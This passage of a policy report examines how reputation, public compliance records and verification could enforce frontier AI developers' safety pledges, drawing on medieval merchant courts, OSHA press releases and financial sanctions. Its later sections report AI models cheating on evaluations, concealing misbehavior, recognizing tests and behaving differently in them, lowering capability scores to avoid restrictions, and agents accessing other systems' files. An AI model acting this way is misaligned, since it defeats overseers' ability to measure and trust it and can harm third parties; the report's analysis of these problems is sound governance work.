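The regulator can use the record to set the developer's standing. The regulator is the only one of these readers whose job is to consider people who have no dealings with the developer.

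### The medieval merchant courts

Reputation works easily between two people who trade every week, because each can punish the other by leaving. A hospital that buys a model once every few years has less influence over the developer and can't see how it treated other customers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyzes the same problem among medieval merchants. In the 12th and 13th centuries, traders from distant cities met at the Champagne fairs in France to exchange goods and promises of later delivery. If a merchant cheated and went home, no state could make him pay. Merchants still brought their disputes to judges, even though the judges could not seize a distant trader's property.

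The model assumes the hardest case, in which no two merchants meet twice and neither knows anything about the other's past. If both are honest, each earns 1 unit. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Without a shared record, everyone cheats, because cheating earns more today and no future partner will hear of it.

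Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each meeting now goes as follows:

1. Each merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated merchant can bring a case at a cost of C, but only if he made the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards the victim a sum, J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J because he loses something in selling assets and moving the money.
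6. If he refuses, the judge adds him to the list.

Merchants won't trade honestly with anyone on the list, which in practice means that they refuse to trade with him at all. This is enough to keep everyone honest if

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Here δ is the discount factor, which the previous section called d. The left side is the value of the honest trade a merchant can expect in future, after paying for his inquiries. It must be at least the cost of paying the judgment, or a cheat will abandon the fairs instead of paying. The judgment must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, his extra profit from cheating, and at least cover the victim's cost of bringing a case.

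A numerical example in the paper shows the system's limits. An honest trade earns 100 coins and cheating earns 700. An inquiry costs 33 coins, a case costs 300, and half of any payment is lost along the way. An award of 300 coins therefore costs the cheat 600, which cancels his extra profit. If δ is 0.9, his future trade is worth about 603 coins, so he barely prefers to pay. If δ falls to 0.8, that trade is worth only 268 coins and he refuses. Victims would foresee this and not bring cases, so the list would be empty even though everyone was cheating.

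The rule that a merchant can't sue unless he first made an inquiry gives him a selfish reason to check his partner. Otherwise each merchant would rather leave checking to the others, because it costs money and mostly benefits other people by making it riskier to cheat them. A licensing law could do something similar by letting large business customers claim compensation for a broken pledge only if they had consulted the public record before buying.

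The system therefore needs cheap inquiries, victims who find it worthwhile to complain, accurate judgments and future trade valuable enough to protect. Frontier AI probably meets the last condition, since a leading developer has a lot of future business to lose. Inquiries would also be cheap. The other two conditions are much harder to meet. Unlike a merchant who receives bad cloth, a customer may never learn that a developer guarded its weights poorly, and a judge may be unable to establish it. The people most at risk from stolen weights may not be customers, so they never had a chance to inquire or refuse to trade.

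Historians also dispute how well the model fits the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, rather than private arrangements among merchants. This finding doesn't affect the model's logic, and Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the local lord might appoint the judges. But it makes the fairs poor evidence for leaving enforcement to reputation alone, since merchants may have paid partly because public authorities backed the courts.

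### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best modern evidence that publicity changes behavior comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the workplaces under their rules. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

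Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty just above the cutoff is probably much like one just below it, except that OSHA publicized only the higher penalty. Employers couldn't easily aim for a penalty below the cutoff, because OSHA had announced the cutoffs only to its own staff. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

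After a press release about a workplace's penalty, other workplaces within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometers, and fewer workers were injured or killed, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by about 48%, so publicity about a nearby penalty seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection did.

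Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. This estimate is less certain than the 73%, because it depends on how many workplaces a release reaches and how much an inspection achieves. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. By either estimate, a press release is much cheaper than the inspections needed to match its effect.

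After the publicity, employers improved a lot where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers who can already make demands of their employer. Customers can sometimes put pressure on employers too. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations.

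Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so a press release about one of them would give the others less new information than OSHA's press releases gave thousands of small employers. Their scarce and mobile researchers might play the role unions played in Johnson's study, but only if those researchers care about the pledge. The violations OSHA publicized endangered the workers themselves, which gave them an obvious reason to respond.

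### Banks that harmed customers and banks that harmed strangers

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measures how investors react when a regulator punishes a company. In the United States, news of an investigation, a charge, a fine and a lawsuit may come out over several years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one announcement. British regulators at the time normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then published the misconduct and the penalty together.

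The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed cases where the news had leaked, the company had not settled the amount of compensation, or something else might have moved the share price. That left 40 cases. For each one, they compared the change in the company's share price, from the day before the announcement to the day after, with the change expected from the wider market's movement.

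On average, the shares lost 1.68% more than expected. After allowing for the fines and compensation, the estimated damage to reputation was nearly nine times the fines. The damage had no clear relationship to the size of the fine and was smaller for larger companies.

In 26 of the cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and share prices fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14, the company had harmed people it didn't trade with, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Share prices in those cases rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

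With only fourteen cases, the result is still compatible with a true fall of around 2%. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it makes sense, because customers who learn that their bank sold unsuitable products to others have reason to worry about their own accounts. If the bank instead failed to stop money laundering, they may disapprove but can expect the same service as before.

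### Polluters

Pollution is a purer case of harm to strangers, and *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found much the same thing. Companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties. Investors seem to have priced in the fines and the cleanup, with little extra for damage to reputation.

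The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the investment firm Mirova. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation. The researchers compared the losses with legal costs in cases where they had figures for both. When they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, legal costs explained about four-fifths of the loss, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

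*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that when companies defrauded investors by publishing false accounts, the loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and repeated the analysis on newer data. They again found no significant reputational penalty on average, although attitudes to pollution have changed since 2000 and investors might be expected to punish it more. Share prices fell less than before, and legal penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value.

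### What this implies for catastrophic AI risk

Most victims of a catastrophic AI failure would have no dealings with the developer. If someone steals a model's weights and uses them to attack a power grid, the people who lose electricity may never have used the model. The studies of banks and polluters suggest that the market would do little to punish the developer for weak security, at least until a disaster happened.

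In some cases customers might even prefer the developer to break its pledge. A developer that blocks 99% of dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, as Anthropic found with its new classifier. A rival with looser safeguards may be more pleasant to use, and a record of its failed misuse test wouldn't necessarily drive customers away.

How well reputation deters a breach depends heavily on whom the breach harms. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could gain $200 million by breaking a pledge. If the breach harms customers and they find out, the developer's value falls by 1%, or $5 billion. Even a one-in-twenty chance of discovery makes the expected loss $250 million, so the developer keeps the pledge. If the breach endangers only strangers and the developer's value doesn't fall, any deterrent has to come from the regulator.

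AI developers may face more pressure than a typical polluter. A model that breaks into other companies' computers might break into a customer's, so buyers may treat an attack on a stranger as a warning. Very large disasters can also anger people they didn't affect. Johnson cites research showing that BP's fuel sales and profit margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. But buyers react only after the disaster. A company that thinks a disaster is unlikely may give little weight to the sales it would lose, and that loss can't exceed what the company is worth.

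Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a column for VoxEU that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers. For frontier AI, this would mean reserving the heaviest legal sanctions for failures in weight security, misuse safeguards and the control of agents, where customers will do the least to punish the developer. It would also mean setting penalties in proportion to the developer's size.

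Publicity can still help prevent harm to strangers if it convinces other companies that the regulator is serious. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and found that fining one plant cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants. So the deterrent was the regulator's reputation, which depended on actual fines. Developers might stop paying attention to an AI regulator that published every breach but punished none of them.

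### Scorecards for AI companies

The United States has no official compliance record for frontier developers, but researchers and campaigners have built partial substitutes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the 2023 pledges. It broke the pledges into specific criteria and checked each company's public documents for evidence that the company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

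The companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero. These zeros don't show that the weights were unprotected, because the scorecard gives the same zero to a company that has done nothing and to one that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it. A company may keep its security private partly because a detailed description could help a thief.

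Relying on published material also favors companies that are good at publishing. OpenAI had the highest score the year before its models attacked Hugging Face. A company can document its policies thoroughly and still make a serious mistake when running a test.

Outsiders can check which signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and METR has compared what the frameworks contain. Of the twelve frameworks in its December 2025 comparison, eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds, but only seven address how to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A test that underestimates a model's ability can leave every other safeguard inactive. The comparison covers only what companies wrote, so a company that ignored its framework would look the same as one that followed it.

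The AI Safety Index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts uses them to grade each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

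These grades are easy for the press to report, but they don't work as a compliance record. They combine whether a company keeps its promises with whether the panel thinks it promised enough, so a company could get a D without breaking any pledge. The grades also depend on the experts' judgment, and some companies don't answer the survey. The institute's own position on AI doesn't make the grades wrong, but a company with a low grade can easily use it to dismiss them.

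Rost offers a better way to present judgments of this kind. In his comparison of governance systems, he listed the evidence behind each rating and marked those he considered borderline. He also warned that another analyst could reasonably disagree, since he had done all the ratings himself. Critics can then challenge one claim about one institution instead of arguing about an overall grade. Company scorecards could do the same, and have two people separately score each pledge.

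### Incidents that only the developer knows about

Even a careful scorer can't record an incident that a developer hasn't disclosed. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia about its agent's access to files in Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Until OpenAI disclosed the access, an outsider compiling the company's record from public sources could not have included it.

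An incident's entry in the public record should give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer first had credible evidence of it, and when the developer told the people affected. The developer is responsible for the delay between the last two dates, which a reader can't calculate from the publication date alone.

The sample license would have covered only part of this problem, because it requires the developer to notify its own regulator within 72 hours but not a foreign government whose files a model has opened. A better version would also require notice to the victim, wherever it is. Foreign governments can't count on their own rules to fill the gap. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed in 2026 had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

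A record built from disclosures can also put honest developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic searched its past tests for break-ins, and a developer that never did so would have a cleaner record. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the same search and recording whether it did.

### China's permits on a written promise

China has tried linking promises to records on a large scale for ordinary business permits. Under a system called "notification and commitment", which the central government promoted nationally from 2020, an agency tells an applicant the permit's conditions. The applicant signs a promise that it meets them, and the agency issues the permit without checking first. Officials inspect later. If they find the promise was false, they can order the company to correct the problem or revoke the permit, and they enter the breach in the company's credit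 record, a government file on how well it obeys the law. A bad record can bring more inspections and other restrictions.

This is the declaration design described earlier, with a lasting record added to the penalty. In 2021 China's central government applied the design nationwide to 37 of 523 types of business permit. The policy limits it to permits where later supervision can correct a breach without serious consequences. A highly capable cyber model would not qualify, since an inspection a month after release can't undo an attack. China also requires more than a signed promise from the generative AI services that must file before launch.

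Faster permits are the system's most obvious benefit and are easy to measure, but they don't show whether companies keep their promises. To learn that, officials would have to compare how often inspectors find violations at companies that got a permit on a promise and at similar companies that went through a full review. Without that comparison, the Chinese system shows that a government can issue promise-based permits on a large scale, but not that the credit records make the promises reliable.

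### Errors, old entries and the right of reply

Public records can do serious damage when they are wrong, and wrong entries may be common even if each check is fairly accurate. Suppose ten developers each make 20 pledges a year, and together they break ten of the 200. If the regulator's checks catch one breach in five, they find two. If the checks also wrongly flag 2% of the 190 kept pledges, they produce about four false alarms, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

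The regulator should therefore investigate a failed check before making a finding of misconduct. The procedure that Armour and colleagues describe in Britain is a good model. The British regulator sent the company a private warning notice with its reasons and proposed penalty, and the company could respond. If the regulator still thought it was right, it published a final notice, even when the company settled, so a company couldn't pay to keep its misconduct secret.

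The drawback is that customers learn nothing during the investigation. This may be acceptable for a late report, but not for a model that is still helping people break into hospitals. In an urgent case, the regulator could immediately publish a warning labelled as provisional and set a deadline for confirming or withdrawing it.

The developer's reply should appear next to the finding, but the deadline for replying should be short, perhaps ten days, so that the developer can't delay publication by staying silent. American law on consumer credit reports is a useful precedent. When a person disputes an entry, the credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and if that doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a brief statement to the file. Most negative entries are removed after seven years.

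The merchant court stopped holding a trader's cheating against him as soon as he paid, because other traders needed to know only about unpaid judgments. AI customers may likewise care mostly about unfixed problems. The regulator also needs to know about past breaches, since a developer that breaks the same pledge every year is unreliable even if it repairs the damage each time. The record can serve both customers and the regulator by marking a breach as repaired instead of deleting it. Minor breaches could be removed from the public version after a few years without another breach, while deliberate concealment could stay on it much longer.

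Model updates quickly make some entries out of date, so each entry should name the version tested, and the regulator should add new test results as soon as it has them. An old result is still some evidence of the developer's care, but a hospital can no longer use it to predict how the current model will behave.

The people who keep the record can also abuse it. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to ruin honest merchants' reputations unless they pay him. They showed that the system can survive some such threats, because a judge known for extortion loses valuable business. A private scorer that sells ratings or advice to developers faces a similar temptation and should disclose who pays it. A government regulator has no customers to lose, so it needs an outside check, such as appeal to a court that can order corrections. The regulator should then send any correction to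 everyone it told about the breach, because an insurer that has already raised the developer's premium may not look at the record again until the next renewal.

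## Which technical pledges can be verified

A regulator can't list a pledge as kept or broken until someone has checked it. *Verification* means establishing, from evidence the developer doesn't control, whether it kept its pledge. This is easy for some pledges and close to impossible for others with current methods, depending mostly on what kind of evidence is needed.

### Four kinds of pledge

Anyone can check whether signatories have kept a pledge to do something publicly, such as the Seoul signatories' pledge to publish safety frameworks by a set date.

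Other pledges concern an *internal process*. A developer might pledge to run certain tests before every release, or to let only named staff access the model's weights. The evidence consists of logs, contracts and people's memories, nearly all of it inside the company. An inspector with enough access can usually determine whether the developer kept the pledge, although the records may be poor or falsified.

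A pledge can also concern a *property of the model*, meaning what it can do or how it tends to behave, such as a pledge that it blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The developer's records can't show whether this is true, because the developer has only seen how the model behaved in the cases it tried. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

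The hardest pledges to check in advance are those about what a developer will do in a situation that has not yet arisen. Anthropic's old promise to pause development was one of these. Until the situation arises, an inspector can examine only the developer's preparations and its reasons to keep its word.

Rost similarly distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone trained in statistics could assess it if the company disclosed it. Rost hypothesizes that disclosure does much less for a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, since even full access to its weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. If he is right, a regulator with unlimited powers of inspection could verify most pledges about internal processes and still be unsure how the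 model would behave outside tests.

Anthropic's three pledges to the Commerce Department in June 2026 concern its processes and its cooperation with officials, so an inspector could have checked them if they had been specific. The September accord's promise that models will not hack other systems in unintended ways concerns the models themselves. Better drafting would make that promise easier to verify, but it would still be difficult.

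### Grading the sample license

Two of the sample license's five conditions, on the test report and the capability threshold, combine two kinds of pledge.

| Condition | Kind of pledge | Who holds the evidence | How a check could err | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a test report within 30 days | Public act, though completeness depends on an internal process | The public for the date; the developer for the raw results | It could miss tests that the developer left out of its records | Easy for the date, moderate for completeness |
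| 2. Block at least 99% of requests in the misuse test | Property of the model | Nobody in full; the regulator collects a sample | The sample could be unlucky or unlike real misuse | Hard |
| 3. Protect the weights to a named standard | Internal process | The developer, and the assessor after a visit | It could miss a control that lapses between visits, or fault one that works in an unfamiliar way | Moderate |
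| 4. Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Internal process | The developer, and sometimes a victim | It could miss incidents nobody noticed, or start the clock at a vague early complaint | Moderate with an outside victim, hard without one |
| 5. Stop widening access past a capability threshold | Future conduct that depends on a property of the model | Nobody until the model passes; then the developer's account logs | The test could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold | Hard for the threshold, moderate for the response |

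The condition on weights is only moderately difficult to verify because an inspector needs to check whether every control in a standard is in place. An inspector could never confirm a promise that nobody could steal the weights, although a theft would disprove it.

The misuse test uses only separate requests, a weakness that a larger sample won't fix. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper published on November 13, 2026, in which Anthropic argues that refusal rates on single requests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model could block 99% of 2,000 separate requests and do much worse over long exchanges. The regulator should therefore include whole conversations in its secret test, though these take longer to write and score.

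The threshold test in the fifth condition is too small. It checks whether the model completes a simulated break-in in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score below 3 about one time in six, and its developer could keep adding users. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach 3 in about 7% of tests. Because the developer runs the test every month, that model would have a 58% chance of reaching the threshold at least once in a year. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, even a model with a 20% success rate would reach the threshold in only about 1% of tests, and a model with a 40% success rate would score below 30 about as rarely. The larger test costs ten times as much to run, which is probably worth it when the result decides whether a company can grow.

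### Adding false alarms to the compliance condition

The earlier condition for keeping a pledge, c ≤ p(F + dL), assumed that the regulator never penalizes a developer that kept its pledge. Now suppose the regulator penalizes every developer that the check flags, and let q, the *false alarm rate*, be the probability that the check flags a developer that kept its pledge.

A developer that breaks the pledge expects to lose p(F + dL), as before. One that keeps it pays c and also expects to lose q(F + dL) through false alarms. Keeping the pledge is the cheaper choice if

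c + q(F + dL) ≤ p(F + dL),

which simplifies to

c ≤ (p − q)(F + dL).

A check's deterrent effect depends on how much more likely it is to flag a guilty developer than an innocent one. In the invented example, keeping the pledge costs $200 million and the full penalty is about $2.7 billion. With a detection rate of 20% and no false alarms, breaking the pledge adds about $540 million in expected penalties, so the developer keeps it. With a false alarm rate of 15%, breaking the pledge adds only about $135 million, so the developer breaks it. Keeping the pledge would then cost about $605 million on average, including $405 million in undeserved penalties, while breaking it would cost about $540 million.

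The regulator could restore the incentive by raising the penalty to $4 billion, since 5% of $4 billion is $200 million. But then an honest developer would expect to lose $600 million to false alarms, three times what it costs to keep the pledge. If the false alarm rate were 19%, the penalty would have to be $20 billion, and the honest developer's expected loss would be $3.8 billion. If the check flagged developers who kept the pledge as often as those who broke it, no penalty would create an incentive to keep it. Long before that point, careful companies would stay out of the market or refuse to make the pledge, and the companies that remained might be the ones that never meant to keep it.

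Improving the check is much better than raising the penalty. Suppose the regulator investigates every flag before punishing anyone, and the investigation confirms nine in ten real breaches and clears nine in ten innocent developers. The detection rate drops slightly, to 18%, but the false alarm rate falls to 1.5%. The right side rises to about $446 million, and the honest developer's expected loss falls to about $40 million.

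However, the investigation needs better evidence than the original check provided. If the regulator just repeated the same weak test and punished developers that failed twice, the rates would fall to 4% and 2.25% (assuming the two results were independent). The right side would be only $47 million, less than with a single test. Investigators can usually find better evidence for a pledge about an internal process, such as access logs or witnesses, but for a pledge about the model they may have only more tests of the same kind.

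### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. A regulator could use a measure like this as a capability threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

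| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose OpenAI had promised to stop adding users if the model's time horizon passed 40 hours. Under METR's standard method, it could have kept adding them, but it would have had to stop for the same model if METR had excluded the cheating attempts.

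A license could fix the scoring rule in advance, which would settle whether the developer had kept its promise but not how capable the model is. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators could get different results without either making a mistake.

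METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment seems reasonable, but it is not strict verification, because OpenAI supplied part of the evidence. METR cautioned that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

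METR's tests and OpenAI's incident reports also showed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR found it partly reassuring that this was detected, since it suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator may therefore have trouble interpreting even a test that finds no faults.

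### Models that recognize tests

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, found that a model's awareness of being tested rose during one experimental training run. Later models have also shown high levels of this awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported that it had already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

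The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

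Evaluators often look for signs of test awareness in what a model writes, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six open-weight models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. In pairs containing one of each, the pattern was stronger for the test question more than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did.

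Those models were much smaller than frontier models. The test questions also came from collections of exam-like problems, so their style may partly explain the pattern. But the study is a good reason not to certify a model as unaware of tests just because it never mentions them.

Two results from November 2026 show that test awareness can distort a check in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, although a model might be expected to behave better when it knows someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

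The models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then tested experimentally whether these guesses caused the difference. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions. Both researchers published through OpenAI, and they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

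If a license required a model to respect warnings at least 75% of the time, a model that did so in 80% of real cases but 50% of test cases would fail the test. This would be a false alarm, because its developer would have kept the pledge.

The other result points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used only one task, and called the result very tentative. If it holds up, a regulator's test could miss a real breach because the model behaves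 better in the test than in ordinary use.

The first type of distortion raises the false alarm rate and the second lowers the detection rate, so both shrink the gap on which the sanction depends. A regulator can't apply a standard correction, because the distortion differs between models and even between versions of the same model. A single overall rate of test awareness wouldn't help much either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found at least three traits that were only weakly related. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends recording what a model infers a test is about, as well as how often it detects one.

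Capability thresholds also have a more direct problem. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on deployment. The fifth condition attaches that kind of consequence to a high score. Nobody has shown that a model would lower its score in a real licensing test, but the regulator shouldn't rely on the test score alone.

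Safety tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A license could therefore rely more on comparisons, for instance by requiring a new version to do at least as well as the last one on the same test. But that would fail if the new version were also better at recognizing the test, and OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

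Evaluators can make tests more realistic by drawing on real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute took tasks from its own staff's use of a programming agent to see whether models could tell its tests from real use. Regulators can also look at what happens after release, but a company's ordinary usage data won't be enough. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

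### When developers work on what the regulator measures

A regulator that can verify only some pledges may decide to enforce those and hope for the best with the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can backfire. (Milgrom had earlier helped develop the model of the merchant courts.)

Holmström and Milgrom analysed an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker gets tired from total hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the worker will put in a reasonable number of hours and split them as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for measured output, the worker can earn more without getting more tired by moving hours from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Any bonus, however small, therefore draws hours away from the unmeasured task. If that task is essential, the employer may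 do best to pay no bonus at all, even though it can measure the other task perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who might neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

A developer faces a similar choice when it assigns its safety staff. Suppose it can cut the chance of a $2.7 billion penalty by two percentage points by moving ten engineers from searching for unknown dangers to preparing for the regulator's misuse test. The move lowers its expected penalty by $54 million, so it moves them. If those engineers would have prevented $100 million of expected harm to the public in their old work, and prevent only $30 million by working on the misuse test, the penalty has made the public worse off. Doubling the penalty would only give the company a stronger reason to move them.

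The reporting condition in the sample license could lead developers to neglect looking for incidents. The regulator can measure how quickly a developer reports an incident once someone inside has noticed it, but can't easily measure how hard the developer looks. A company with a prompt, well-staffed reporting office could meet every deadline yet report almost nothing because it spends very little on the monitoring that finds incidents.

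Something similar can happen within a model, because developers train models to score well on the measures they use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate.

The problem is less serious when the two tasks support each other. Good access logs help protect the weights and help investigators reconstruct an incident, so enforcing one condition improves compliance with the other. A rich company can also hire more people instead of reassigning its current staff, although experienced safety researchers are scarce.

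Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A license could require a separate team that searches for dangers outside the official tests, with its own budget and pay that doesn't depend on the results of those tests. The regulator couldn't measure how well the team searched, but it could check that the team existed and that the company hadn't given it other work. The regulator should also keep changing the misuse test. If developers can't predict what it will cover, the best way to prepare is to improve their safeguards in general.

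Their result is also an argument against very large penalties for failing a single test. After a first failure, the sample license restricts access and gives the developer 14 days to repair the model. This probably distorts the developer's priorities less than an immediate suspension would.

### Processes, margins and refusals

One reply is that developers should promise processes instead of outcomes. A developer can't prove that its model will never deceive anyone, but inspectors can already check whether it ran specified tests, kept the logs and gave the safety team power to stop a release.

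A company can follow a process faithfully and still release a dangerous model. Some process pledges are still valuable because they preserve evidence about the model itself. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a developer penalizes suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR counted OpenAI's policy of not training against this reasoning as a positive sign, along with its extensive monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents. A license could require all three, which would be more useful than requiring another committee. Training records and monitoring logs would show whether the developer had complied.

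Process pledges also help verify future conduct. The regulator can't observe in advance how a developer will react to a real threshold result, but it can run a drill by sending a simulated result and checking whether new sign-ups stop within 24 hours. A successful drill shows that the developer can keep its pledge, but not that it would choose to when a real stop would cost $200 million, so the sanctions have to provide the incentive to comply.

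Another reply is to set safety margins, so that the developer must act well before the model reaches a dangerous level. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' frameworks leave buffers of different sizes between a test and the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, includes early warning tests with their own alert levels.

A safety margin makes a developer much less likely to fail a test through bad luck in sampling. A model that blocks exactly 99% of dangerous requests would fail the sample license's misuse test about 44% of the time, and would have about a 90% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests. A model that blocks 99.3% would fail about one test in twenty. A developer can fund that improvement, which also benefits the public.

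Safety margins work badly when the size of the measurement error is unknown. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest. If a regulator wanted to act before a model's time horizon reached 300 hours, and its measurement could be too low by that factor, it would have to act at a measured 12.5 hours. Many harmless models would reach that level. The regulator would miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if false alarms do little harm. Crossing an early threshold should therefore lead to closer testing or a slower expansion rather than a penalty or a mark against the developer's standing.

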